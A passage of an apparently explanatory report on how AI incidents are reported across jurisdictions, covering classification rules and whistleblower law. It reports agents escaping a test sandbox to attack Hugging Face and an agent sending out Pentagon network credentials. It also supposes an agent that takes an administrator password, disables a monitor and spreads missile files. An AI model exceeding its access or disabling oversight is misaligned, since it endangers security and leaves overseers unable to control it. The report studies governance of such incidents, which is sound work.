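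- **Privacy Act:** An organisation must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. The duty falls on the organisation that holds the information, and a portal for statistics may hold none of the relevant kind.
- **Critical infrastructure law:** Operators must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and others within 72 hours. The duty falls on the operator of the affected asset, not on whoever caused the incident.
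- **Cyber Security Act 2024:** Businesses above a certain size must report ransom payments within 72 hours. Nobody is reported to have demanded a ransom here.

The agency that ran the portal may have had to report the breach under the government's internal rules once OpenAI told it.

Australia's 2024 act created a Cyber Incident Review Board, which examines the causes of major incidents without assigning blame. The United States currently has no equivalent. If an organisation refuses a voluntary request for documents, the board can require it to produce them. If an incident is serious or novel enough to qualify, the board could examine how an agent got into a government portal and why nobody there saw it, but it would have more trouble finding out what happened inside OpenAI.

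Australia's parliament also received an AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill in September, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen. A power to shut down a model would have been of little use against the June breach, because the agent had finished almost three months before the government learned of it.

### China

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require providers to report illegal content to the authorities when they find it. The rules, like the EU's AI Act, exempt research that has not led to a service for the public, so they might not cover an agent that escaped during an internal test.

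A broader set of rules could apply instead. China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025 and cover anyone who operates a network or provides services through one in China. The deadlines depend on who suffers the incident:

| Who must report | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | 1 hour | The authority that protects the sector, and the police |
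| Central government bodies | 2 hours | Their own department's cyberspace office |
| Other network operators | 4 hours | The provincial cyberspace administration |

The bodies that receive these reports must quickly alert national authorities to the most serious incidents, in some cases within half an hour. The operator can send a partial report first and add details later, but must file a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident. Officials may reduce or waive a penalty if the operator had taken reasonable precautions, reported as required and responded well, which gives companies some incentive to report early.

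The deadlines apply only to incidents that the rules class as "relatively major" or worse. An incident can reach that level by causing direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or exposing the personal information of more than a million people. It can also qualify by posing some other serious threat to national security, public order or the economy, a general category that gives officials wide discretion.

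China's reporting rules cover harm from software faults and human error as well as outside attacks. A Chinese developer might therefore have to report an agent that badly damaged the developer's own network, whether or not the agent counted as an "intruder". The duty is less clear if the agent attacked a company abroad, because the rules mainly concern networks in China and harm to Chinese interests. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could also fall below the reporting threshold if it caused little measurable loss.

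A four-hour deadline would leave a developer almost no time to understand what its agents had done. That is reasonable if officials can help contain an attack still under way, but less so for an incident that ended weeks ago. China also published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen. The earlier versions gave guidance on risks but set no binding deadlines.

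### Do governments pass reports to one another?

Within the EU, a developer's report can go to both the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has a confidentiality agreement with them. This provision lets the Commission pass on a developer's report, but does not require it to do so or give foreign victims a right to be told.

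The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the July intrusion, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and a warning not to treat the information as the OECD's official view. The monitor helps researchers count and compare incidents, but it can't alert governments to those that companies and officials have kept confidential.

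The OECD has also developed a common format for incident reports. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), says the EU's reporting rules aim to match that format where possible. If regulators used the same categories, they could compare reports more easily, and companies would not have to write each one from scratch. Regulators would still need an agreement to share the reports.

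Police forces have better-established connections. Under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, member countries keep contact points open around the clock to help one another preserve electronic evidence. The United States, Britain, Australia and most EU countries belong to it, but China does not. These contacts are useful once someone suspects a crime, but less suited to handling a developer's warning that its agents have started to leave a sandbox.

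Buza and Yönt Gökcen report that 20 governments and the EU adopted a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September. Governments can make such a call without accepting any legal duty to share what companies tell them. They can also agree to alert one another directly about an incident, but that helps only if one of them has learned of it.

None of these arrangements automatically sends a developer's report from one government to another. On 6 November the Commission was still asking OpenAI how many incidents it had experienced. Ten days later, California said in its lawsuit that the company had reported more than 80 to the state.

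## How do security clearances limit who can be told?

Secrecy law left OpenAI free to tell anyone about the Hugging Face intrusion, because the company was running its own test on its own computers and the US government normally cannot classify a private company's research. If the same agents had been working on a classified military network, most of the officials who have since questioned OpenAI would have had no right to hear the details.

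### How information becomes classified

Classified information is information that the government has formally restricted because its release could damage national security. The main rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed. Only the president, the vice president and officials with specific authority can make the original decision to classify something, and the information must meet three conditions:

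- The government owns or controls it, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- It concerns one of eight subjects, which include military plans, intelligence activities, scientific matters relating to national security, and weaknesses in systems important to national security.
- The official can identify or describe the damage that its release could reasonably be expected to cause.

Information is classified as Confidential if its release could be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave.

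The condition on ownership and control protects AI companies. If OpenAI learns from its own tests that a model can break into power stations, no official can classify that result under the order, however alarming officials find it. If the National Security Agency (NSA) pays OpenAI to run the same test, the company is producing the result for the government, which can then classify it.

People who copy or summarise classified material must carry over its markings. If an AI agent condenses 50 secret reports into one page, that page will usually be secret too. Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. Agents are good at gathering scattered facts, so they could produce such a collection without anyone intending it.

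The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. An official could still keep an embarrassing failure secret without breaking this rule, because an honest report on an agent that broke its limits will usually describe a weakness in a system, which officials may legitimately classify. People with authorised access can challenge a classification and appeal to a panel of several agencies, but outsiders can hardly do so if they don't know the report exists.

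### Two laws that reach private research

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a separate category called Restricted Data. It covers information about designing, making and using nuclear weapons, producing nuclear material, and using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the information. The category can apply no matter who produced the information, so lawyers often call such data "born secret".

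In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to obtain a court order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court decided how far the law can restrict private work.

A developer that tests whether its model can help design a nuclear weapon could accidentally produce Restricted Data. It could still report that the test had gone wrong, but even without a government contract, it might have to leave out the model's answers.

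The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 matters less here because its secrecy orders cover only inventions described in patent applications, and an account of what an agent did would seldom reveal one. The Act lets the head of the patent office order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. An order lasts for a year, and the government can renew it. Anyone who knowingly breaks one can go to prison for up to two years.

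### Secrets that do not require a clearance

Companies often describe all their confidential records as "sensitive", but only some of those records are classified.

| Kind of information | Why people must protect it | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | The government decided that its release could damage national security | People with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know |
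| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits controls on it | People with a lawful government purpose, subject to extra limits on some kinds |
| Export-controlled technical data | The Commerce or State Department restricts its transfer to foreign countries and people | US citizens and permanent residents; other people may need a licence |
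| Trade secrets | The information has commercial value because its owner keeps it secret | Anyone the owner chooses, and officials who can legally demand it |

These differences affect what a company can refuse to hand over. A state attorney general with a valid subpoena can usually obtain trade secrets, although a judge may limit who else sees them. Export rules do not normally stop a company from showing technical data to an American official, but they might stop it from sending the same data to the European Commission.

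A reported case from this year involved controlled unclassified information (CUI). According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, which relays a WIRED investigation, a contractor at the consulting firm Accenture connected a personal Claude agent to NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network. The agent reportedly had administrator access for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

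Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. It did not say who investigated or whether it denied that the agent had been connected. Sources told WIRED that the company should have reported the incident within 72 hours under its defence contract rules, but nobody has publicly established that those rules applied.

The Pentagon's classified networks are not connected to outside networks, so an AI agent on them could not easily send a file to a public website. It could still read files inside the network that it had no reason to open. A former NSA hacker told WIRED that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system but differently once someone moved it to a classified one.

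### Clearances, need to know and compartments

A person can see classified information only if the government has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know that particular information for their work. For example, someone with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines has no right to read classified information about satellites if their work doesn't require it.

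Before granting a clearance, the government investigates a person's background, including their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Only US citizens can hold a clearance, although the government occasionally gives noncitizens limited access to classified information. Many AI researchers are foreign nationals, so the engineer who best understands a model may not be allowed to see what it did on a classified network.

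A company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance. To get one, it needs a government agency or a company that already has a clearance to sponsor it for particular work. The government then checks whether foreign investors could influence the company and clears some of its senior managers. The company must also appoint a security officer and someone to run a programme for detecting insider threats, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

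Other directors can remain uncleared if the company formally excludes them from classified information. Excluding them could weaken the company's internal oversight, because a board committee on AI safety could not examine an incident on a classified network unless its members had clearances and a need to know.

Intelligence agencies further restrict their most sensitive material by dividing it into compartments, and a person needs separate approval for each one. A special access programme applies similar limits to a particular project, such as a new weapon. Only the heads of six departments and agencies, or their principal deputies, can create such a programme without special authorisation from the president. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary clearance rules are not enough to protect it.

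Even the office that oversees the classification system can have limited access. An agency head can restrict knowledge of a special access programme within that office to the director and one other employee, or to the director alone if the programme is extraordinarily sensitive.

### Why AI companies now have to deal with these rules

In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the approval covers networks that handle secret data and a higher tier for the most classified systems. Some of the companies were still finalising their contracts at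 the time.

Anthropic was not on the list. Its Claude model was already in use on classified networks through software from Palantir, a defence contractor, but the administration had tried to ban the company from government work.

The number of agents could grow quickly. In five months, Pentagon staff deployed hundreds of thousands of them on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform. If staff use agents on the same scale on secret networks, a loss of control there is a realistic possibility. Lau and Frame (2026) report in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than 600 Google employees had urged their company to reject the classified work. The employees argued that the contract's broad wording left few enforceable limits on how the military could use the company's AI. Secrecy would also make it hard for employees to find out whether the military respected those limits.

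In June, Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer could therefore learn that its model crossed the threshold but not exactly why, and it could not publish a classified score.

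Keeping such tests secret makes sense because a published test could show attackers which weaknesses the government worries about, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether officials treat companies consistently. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, complained after a separate dispute in June that the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". Ball had an interest in the matter because he was about to join OpenAI, but classified thresholds would make the problem he described worse.

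The same month, Trump signed a memorandum on how military and intelligence agencies should use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, within 90 days. It also calls for a classified annex, so some rules on AI incidents may be secret.

The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as dealing with poor performance, data loss or data spillage, whether intentional or not. Spillage usually means that information has reached a system or people not authorised to have it. The memorandum's definition fits a broken model or a leak better than a loss of control, because an agent that steals a password to complete its task may not count as performing poorly.

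### What a cleared contractor must report

A company that handles classified information must follow the industrial security rule, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule's reporting duties appear in eCFR's *Reporting requirements*. Most reports go to the government body that supervises the company's security, which for most defence contractors is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA).

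| What happened | Who must receive a report | When |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber incident on a defence contractor's classified system | The Defense Department's security office | Immediately |
| Loss or compromise of classified information | The agency that supervises the contractor's security | Promptly, once a preliminary inquiry confirms it |
| Possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversion | The FBI, with a copy to the supervising agency | Promptly, in writing |
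| An emergency that leaves a site unable to protect classified material | The supervising agency | As soon as possible |
| Damaging information about a cleared employee, or a suspicious contact | The supervising agency | No fixed deadline in the rule |

Security Executive Agent Directive 3, a policy from the Director of National Intelligence, requires cleared employees to report matters such as foreign travel, close foreign contacts and worrying behaviour by cleared colleagues. The industrial security rule extended these duties to all cleared contractor staff (Federal Register, 2020).

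The clearance system is designed on the assumption that people are the main danger. An employee must report a colleague who repeatedly breaks security rules, but the directive does not count an AI agent as a colleague. After a compromise, the contractor's final report must give the full name and Social Security number of whoever was primarily responsible. If an agent caused the compromise, the contractor may have to decide whether to name the employee who started the agent, the engineer who set its permissions, or nobody.

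### An agent exceeds its limits on a classified network

Suppose a contractor runs a secret network for the Defense Department and uses an agent to sort maintenance records for military aircraft. The agent runs on a model from a separate company in California. The agent finds an administrator's password, opens secret files about a missile and turns off a monitor that was slowing it down. It then copies some of the missile files into a folder that 200 aircraft mechanics can open. Nothing leaves the network, and nobody is hurt.

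| Who might want to know | Must someone tell them? | Can they see the classified details? |
|---|---|---|
| The contracting agency | Yes | Yes, if the officials need to know |
| Its inspector general | Only if there is credible evidence of certain offences, such as fraud | Yes, though the Secretary of Defense can block some inquiries |
| The armed services committees | Only if the Secretary considers significant harm likely | Yes |
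| The intelligence committees | Only if the incident involves a significant intelligence matter | Yes |
| Other members of Congress | No | Usually only if the department or a committee agrees |
| A state attorney general | No | No, unless a federal agency grants access |
| Cal OES, California's emergency office | Probably not | No, unless a federal agency grants access |
| An outside evaluator | No | Only with a clearance and a need to know, or in an emergency |

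The contractor must report to DCSA immediately because the agent has interfered with a classified system. The report must describe the agent's technique and summarise any military information the agent may have compromised. The mechanics have clearances but no need to know about the missile, so the contractor must also investigate whether the copied files amount to a compromise. If they do, DCSA passes the contractor's final report to the contracting agency. The contract will probably also require the contractor to tell that agency directly.

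Contractors must report possible sabotage to the FBI. If an AI agent disables a monitor, that might look like sabotage until someone finds out why the agent did it, so a cautious contractor would call the FBI early.

These duties would inform the government quickly, but they might not reveal the cause. Pentagon investigators can ask for access to the contractor's equipment, but the rule requires only enough access to establish whether military information left the contractor's network, and in this example none did. The contract may give investigators broader rights, and DCSA can pressure the contractor by threatening to withdraw its permission to run the network. A contractor that loses its facility clearance loses its classified business, which is probably a greater threat than any fine under California's AI law.

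The contractor can share the logs with engineers at the model's developer only if they have clearances and need the information. The developer's other safety researchers might keep working on the same model without knowing what it had done. The developer may also be unable to stop the agent, because the June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or change an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. This protects troops from a supplier suddenly withdrawing its product, but it makes the government responsible for acting quickly when a model misbehaves.

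Defense Department contractors must normally tell the department's inspector general about credible evidence of fraud, bribery and some related offences connected with a contract. An agent's misconduct alone does not trigger this duty, but the duty might apply if the contractor knowingly charged the government for monitoring it never carried out.

Anyone with authorised access can still bring the incident to the inspector general, who can demand records from the department and subpoena them from the contractor. These powers make the inspector general the best-placed official outside the chain of command to ask why the agent had access to an administrator's password. However, the Secretary of Defense can block an inquiry that needs certain sensitive information, such as operational plans or intelligence, but must explain the decision to Congress.

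The Secretary of Defense must notify the armed services committees of any security failure or compromise of classified information that the Secretary considers likely to cause significant harm to national security. The notice is due within 30 days after the department determines that the incident occurred. If 200 mechanics with security clearances could briefly open some missile files, the Secretary might reasonably decide that significant harm was unlikely. The committees would then learn of the incident only through a voluntary briefing or a tip.

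Intelligence agencies must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant failures. Sorting aircraft records is not an intelligence activity, so this duty would not normally apply. It could apply if the agent had been sorting intercepted messages for the NSA.

Special access programmes further limit who can be told. The Defense Department normally reports on these programmes to the armed services committees and the defence appropriations subcommittees. For a few "waived" programmes, the Secretary can limit reporting to the chair and senior minority member of each panel. If the missile belonged to a waived programme, most members of the armed services committees might never learn of the incident.

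**Other members of Congress.** Members of Congress do not need security clearances, because their elected office gives them access, but their staff do. In practice, the executive branch and the committees that hold classified material decide which other members can see it. The new House caucus on AI safety, for example, would have no special right to a briefing. If the House creates a select committee on AI, the founding resolution should say how it will receive and store classified information.

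A member of Congress who learns classified details could reveal them in a speech there without being prosecuted, because the Constitution protects what members say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. The House or Senate can still punish a member who does this.

A state attorney general does not get access to classified information simply by holding office. Federal agencies can give state officials clearances, usually for work on terrorism or protecting infrastructure. A state subpoena doesn't authorise a contractor to hand over classified records. The attorney general could still demand the developer's unclassified records, such as its own tests of the model and its promises to other customers. Those might show that the developer knew of the problem, without revealing what happened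 on the network.

**Cal OES.** The incident probably falls outside California's SB 53, because nobody was injured and the agent turned off the contractor's monitor without deceiving the model's developer.

If the agent's loss of control injured a mechanic, the developer would have to report the incident, but the contractor might not be allowed to tell the developer about it. If the developer did find out, it could not include classified details in its report. Because SB 53 requires so little detail, the developer might be able to write an unclassified report with the federal agency's approval. That would be impossible if the incident's existence were secret. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

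SB 53 lets developers remove information from the safety documents they publish when necessary to protect national security or comply with federal law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This provision does not cover incident reports, which go to the state in confidence. But Cal OES's yearly summary of incidents must leave out anything that would compromise national security, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. Readers may not be able to tell whether Cal OES left something out.

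The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research could examine the July intrusion because OpenAI was free to invite them. The contractor in this example could not give evaluators the same access until a federal agency had sponsored them for clearances, which can take months, and agreed that they needed to see the logs.

In an emergency, an agency head can authorise officials to disclose classified information to people without clearances when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. If the agent were still spreading through a network that controlled weapons, the agency could call in whoever best understood the model. Officials would have to reveal as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information would stay classified. This exception could help stop an incident but would be hard to use for a review after the danger had passed.

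### What happens if the incident reaches a court

The state-secrets privilege lets the federal government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if revealing it would endanger national security. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The privilege belongs to the government, so a contractor cannot claim it to protect itself or waive it to prove its innocence.

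The leading case concerned an accident report. In 1948 a US Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its report on the crash. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures but did not explain how the secret equipment worked. The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005.

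That history is a good reason for judges to read an incident report before they agree to exclude it. Judges sometimes read these reports privately, but *Reynolds* does not require them to do so in every case. They also have some reason for caution, because a detail that looks harmless to them could help a foreign intelligence service that already knows the rest.

The government can sometimes invoke the state secrets privilege even after the press has reported the information. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government block testimony from two former CIA contractors about a secret prison in Poland, even though journalists and a European court had already identified the country. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff might not be able to question a contractor's engineers about an AI agent on a military network, even if the story had already leaked to the press.

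If a judge accepts the privilege, the case can continue with whatever evidence remains. But the judge may have to dismiss it if the plaintiff can't prove the claim without the secret evidence, or if the defendant would need that evidence for a valid defence. Someone injured by an agent on a classified network could therefore lose a strong case for reasons unrelated to what the contractor did.

California's suit against OpenAI should largely avoid this problem because its central claims concern tests on the company's own computers. But if the state asked for records of OpenAI's work on classified networks, the federal government could step in and claim the privilege.

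In criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document if the defendant can still make a fair defence. If no summary is good enough and the government won't release the document, the judge can dismiss the charges. Prosecutors who suspected a contractor of hiding an agent's misconduct would have to decide early whether a conviction was worth the secrets a trial might reveal.

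## What protects an employee who reports a danger?

Engineers at an AI company can learn of a danger months before any official does. If their work is unclassified, no secrecy law stops them from reporting the danger, but their employer might fire them or sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. US employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so an employee needs a law that protects the particular report they want to make.

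Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but a company can test a dangerous model carelessly without breaking any law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Private-sector employees rely on federal laws for particular fields, such as aviation and finance, and on state laws, most of which protect only reports of suspected violations. Some states, including New York and Illinois, also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The general whistleblower law in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, does not.

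### Warnings from inside OpenAI

Two kinds of agreement can keep AI employees quiet. A confidentiality agreement bars them from revealing company information, while a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even if everything they say is already public.

In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused although he had nearly $2 million at stake. The company backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues say the law had offered him little protection.

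In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after those channels failed.

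A more recent case shows that employees can report a danger to the right people without getting it fixed. On 29 September 2026, as Lau and colleagues noted, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of testing. According to DT Next's reprint of the article, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees emailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures.

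OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, so readers have reason for some caution, but its reporters saw the messages themselves.

The article does not describe any punishment of the two employees. Laws against retaliation can make it safer to send such an email, but an executive can still ignore it. Employees then need somewhere else to take the warning.

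### What SB 53 protects

Besides requiring incident reports, California's SB 53 added whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code. A frontier developer must not punish a "covered employee" for making a protected report, or use a contract or company policy to prevent such a report. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

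The employee must have reasonable cause to believe at least one of the following:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that apply to incident reports.
- The developer has violated SB 53's rules on safety and transparency.

SB 53 protects reports about danger only when the risk is catastrophic, but a report about a violation does not have to meet any threshold of harm. An engineer who knows that a large developer skipped a test it had promised in its safety framework is therefore protected when reporting this, even if nobody was in danger. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the law for protecting safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, which is true only of reports about danger.

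If an engineer at OpenAI had wanted to warn the state in late May, when staff saw agents reaching the internet, the engineer might have struggled to show reasonable cause to believe that mass casualties were a foreseeable result. The engineer would have had a better case if the company had promised in its framework to isolate or monitor such tests and was not doing so.

A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Attorney General runs a hotline for these reports. Cal OES is not on the list, so an employee who reported through its public portal would need protection from another law.

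Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. If the two OpenAI employees were covered and their concerns qualified, a report through this channel should have reached the whole board, not just the executives who wanted the tests to continue.

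An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation protects only employees who have reasonable cause for their belief. If the company worked out who had sent a sincere but poorly founded report, that employee might have no protection under SB 53.

### What an employee can win under SB 53

An employee can sue over retaliation without waiting for the Attorney General to act. This matters because the strength of SB 53's other rules depends heavily on the agencies that enforce them, according to a CalMatters interview with Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the state report that shaped the law.

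Retaliation is hard to prove because the employer usually controls the evidence and can give another reason for a dismissal. In January, for example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. She denies discriminating against him.

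SB 53 makes such disputes easier for the employee. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. But the law might not have helped this executive, because her reported concerns do not obviously involve a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53.

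A judge can also issue a temporary order against the developer while the case continues. The employee only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. If the employee wins, the judge can make the company pay their legal fees. SB 53's $1 million penalty does not apply to retaliation.

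According to CalMatters, the public cannot obtain employees' reports through records requests. This protects the employee's identity and the company's secrets. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports reviewed, but readers will not be able to tell which companies they concerned.

### Workers whom SB 53 leaves out

An on-call security engineer who responds to runaway agents is probably a covered employee. A researcher who trains models, or a network engineer who notices strange traffic, may not be, because managing that risk is not their job. This is a poor way to choose whom to protect, since anyone who works with agents might be the first to see one escape. The definition also covers only employees, which excludes independent contractors, and it does not mention former employees.

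Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, fills part of this gap. It protects employees, whatever their job, who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of a state or federal law or regulation. They can report to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 confirms that staff who are not covered employees can use Section 1102.5 to report violations of SB 53. A network engineer who discovers that the company has lied about its safety framework and reports it is therefore protected.

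Section 1102.5 does not protect an engineer who reports a frightening test that breaks no rule. It also does not cover contractors, although California law treats many people as employees even when their contracts say otherwise. Nor does it stop an employer from acting against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, which could include much of the evidence at an AI company.

### Federal limits on secrecy agreements

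Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from civil and criminal trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer. The disclosure must be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee could therefore give the Attorney General logs as evidence that OpenAI had misled the public about its monitoring. The employee's claim to immunity would be weaker if the logs were evidence only that a lawful test was dangerous.

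The immunity does not excuse breaking into a system to get the documents. It also does not stop an employer from firing an employee, who would need SB 53 or another retaliation law for that protection. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with staff and contractors, or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer that does neither cannot claim extra damages or legal fees under the federal act from a worker who was not given this notice.

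A separate SEC rule, Rule 21F-17, prohibits anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent that communication. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

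In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected the right to make protected disclosures. The SEC has not announced a case over these agreements.

The SEC rule only helps an employee whose concern involves investors. A warning that a model might hurt people is not enough if nobody misled investors. An engineer who tells the SEC that executives misled investors about the security of testing can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties if the agency collects more than $1 million. An employee who reports to the SEC in writing can also sue over retaliation.

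### The European Union

In 2019 the EU adopted a directive that protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees.

It also covers some dangerous conduct that isn't clearly illegal. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a law without strictly violating it, and people can report a breach that is very likely but hasn't happened yet. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who thinks the company is ignoring a serious danger can often report it as a suspected breach.

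A careless test of an unreleased model might break no European rule, because the Act has an exemption for research and testing. But to be protected, an employee who reports the test needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the law covers it. Lawyers and the Commission disagree about how far the exemption extends, so an engineer who misjudges its scope should still be protected.

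Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but an employee can report directly to a regulator. The Commission's AI Office opened its own online channel in November 2025. People can submit reports anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions without learning who they are.

An employer that punishes someone after a report must prove that it had another reason. An employee is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

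These protections work through the national laws of EU countries. An OpenAI employee in Dublin could seek a remedy in Ireland, but a colleague in San Francisco who contacted the AI Office would probably have no practical European remedy if the company fired them. The colleague might also face a trade-secrets lawsuit, because the American immunity covers disclosures to American officials, not to the AI Office.

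### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would give AI workers the same protections across the country. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

Its definitions address the problem the "Right to Warn" letter described. Workers could report an "AI violation", meaning either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report a security weakness that might let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, notes that they would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law, but the text requires their belief to be reasonable.

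Sayidali and colleagues apply this standard to the Hugging Face intrusion. They say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who recognised the risk beforehand and warned the government. The bill would require the employee to show a reasonable belief that the company was failing to deal with a specific danger, but not to predict 50 casualties or identify a violation.

The 2025 text of the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding contractors. A worker could report to a manager, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The worker's conduct must be lawful, so the bill would not protect someone who gave classified information to a person with no right to see it.

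An employer could not fire, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass a worker for a protected report. A worker who won a claim would get their job back, double their lost pay, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could take away these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first.

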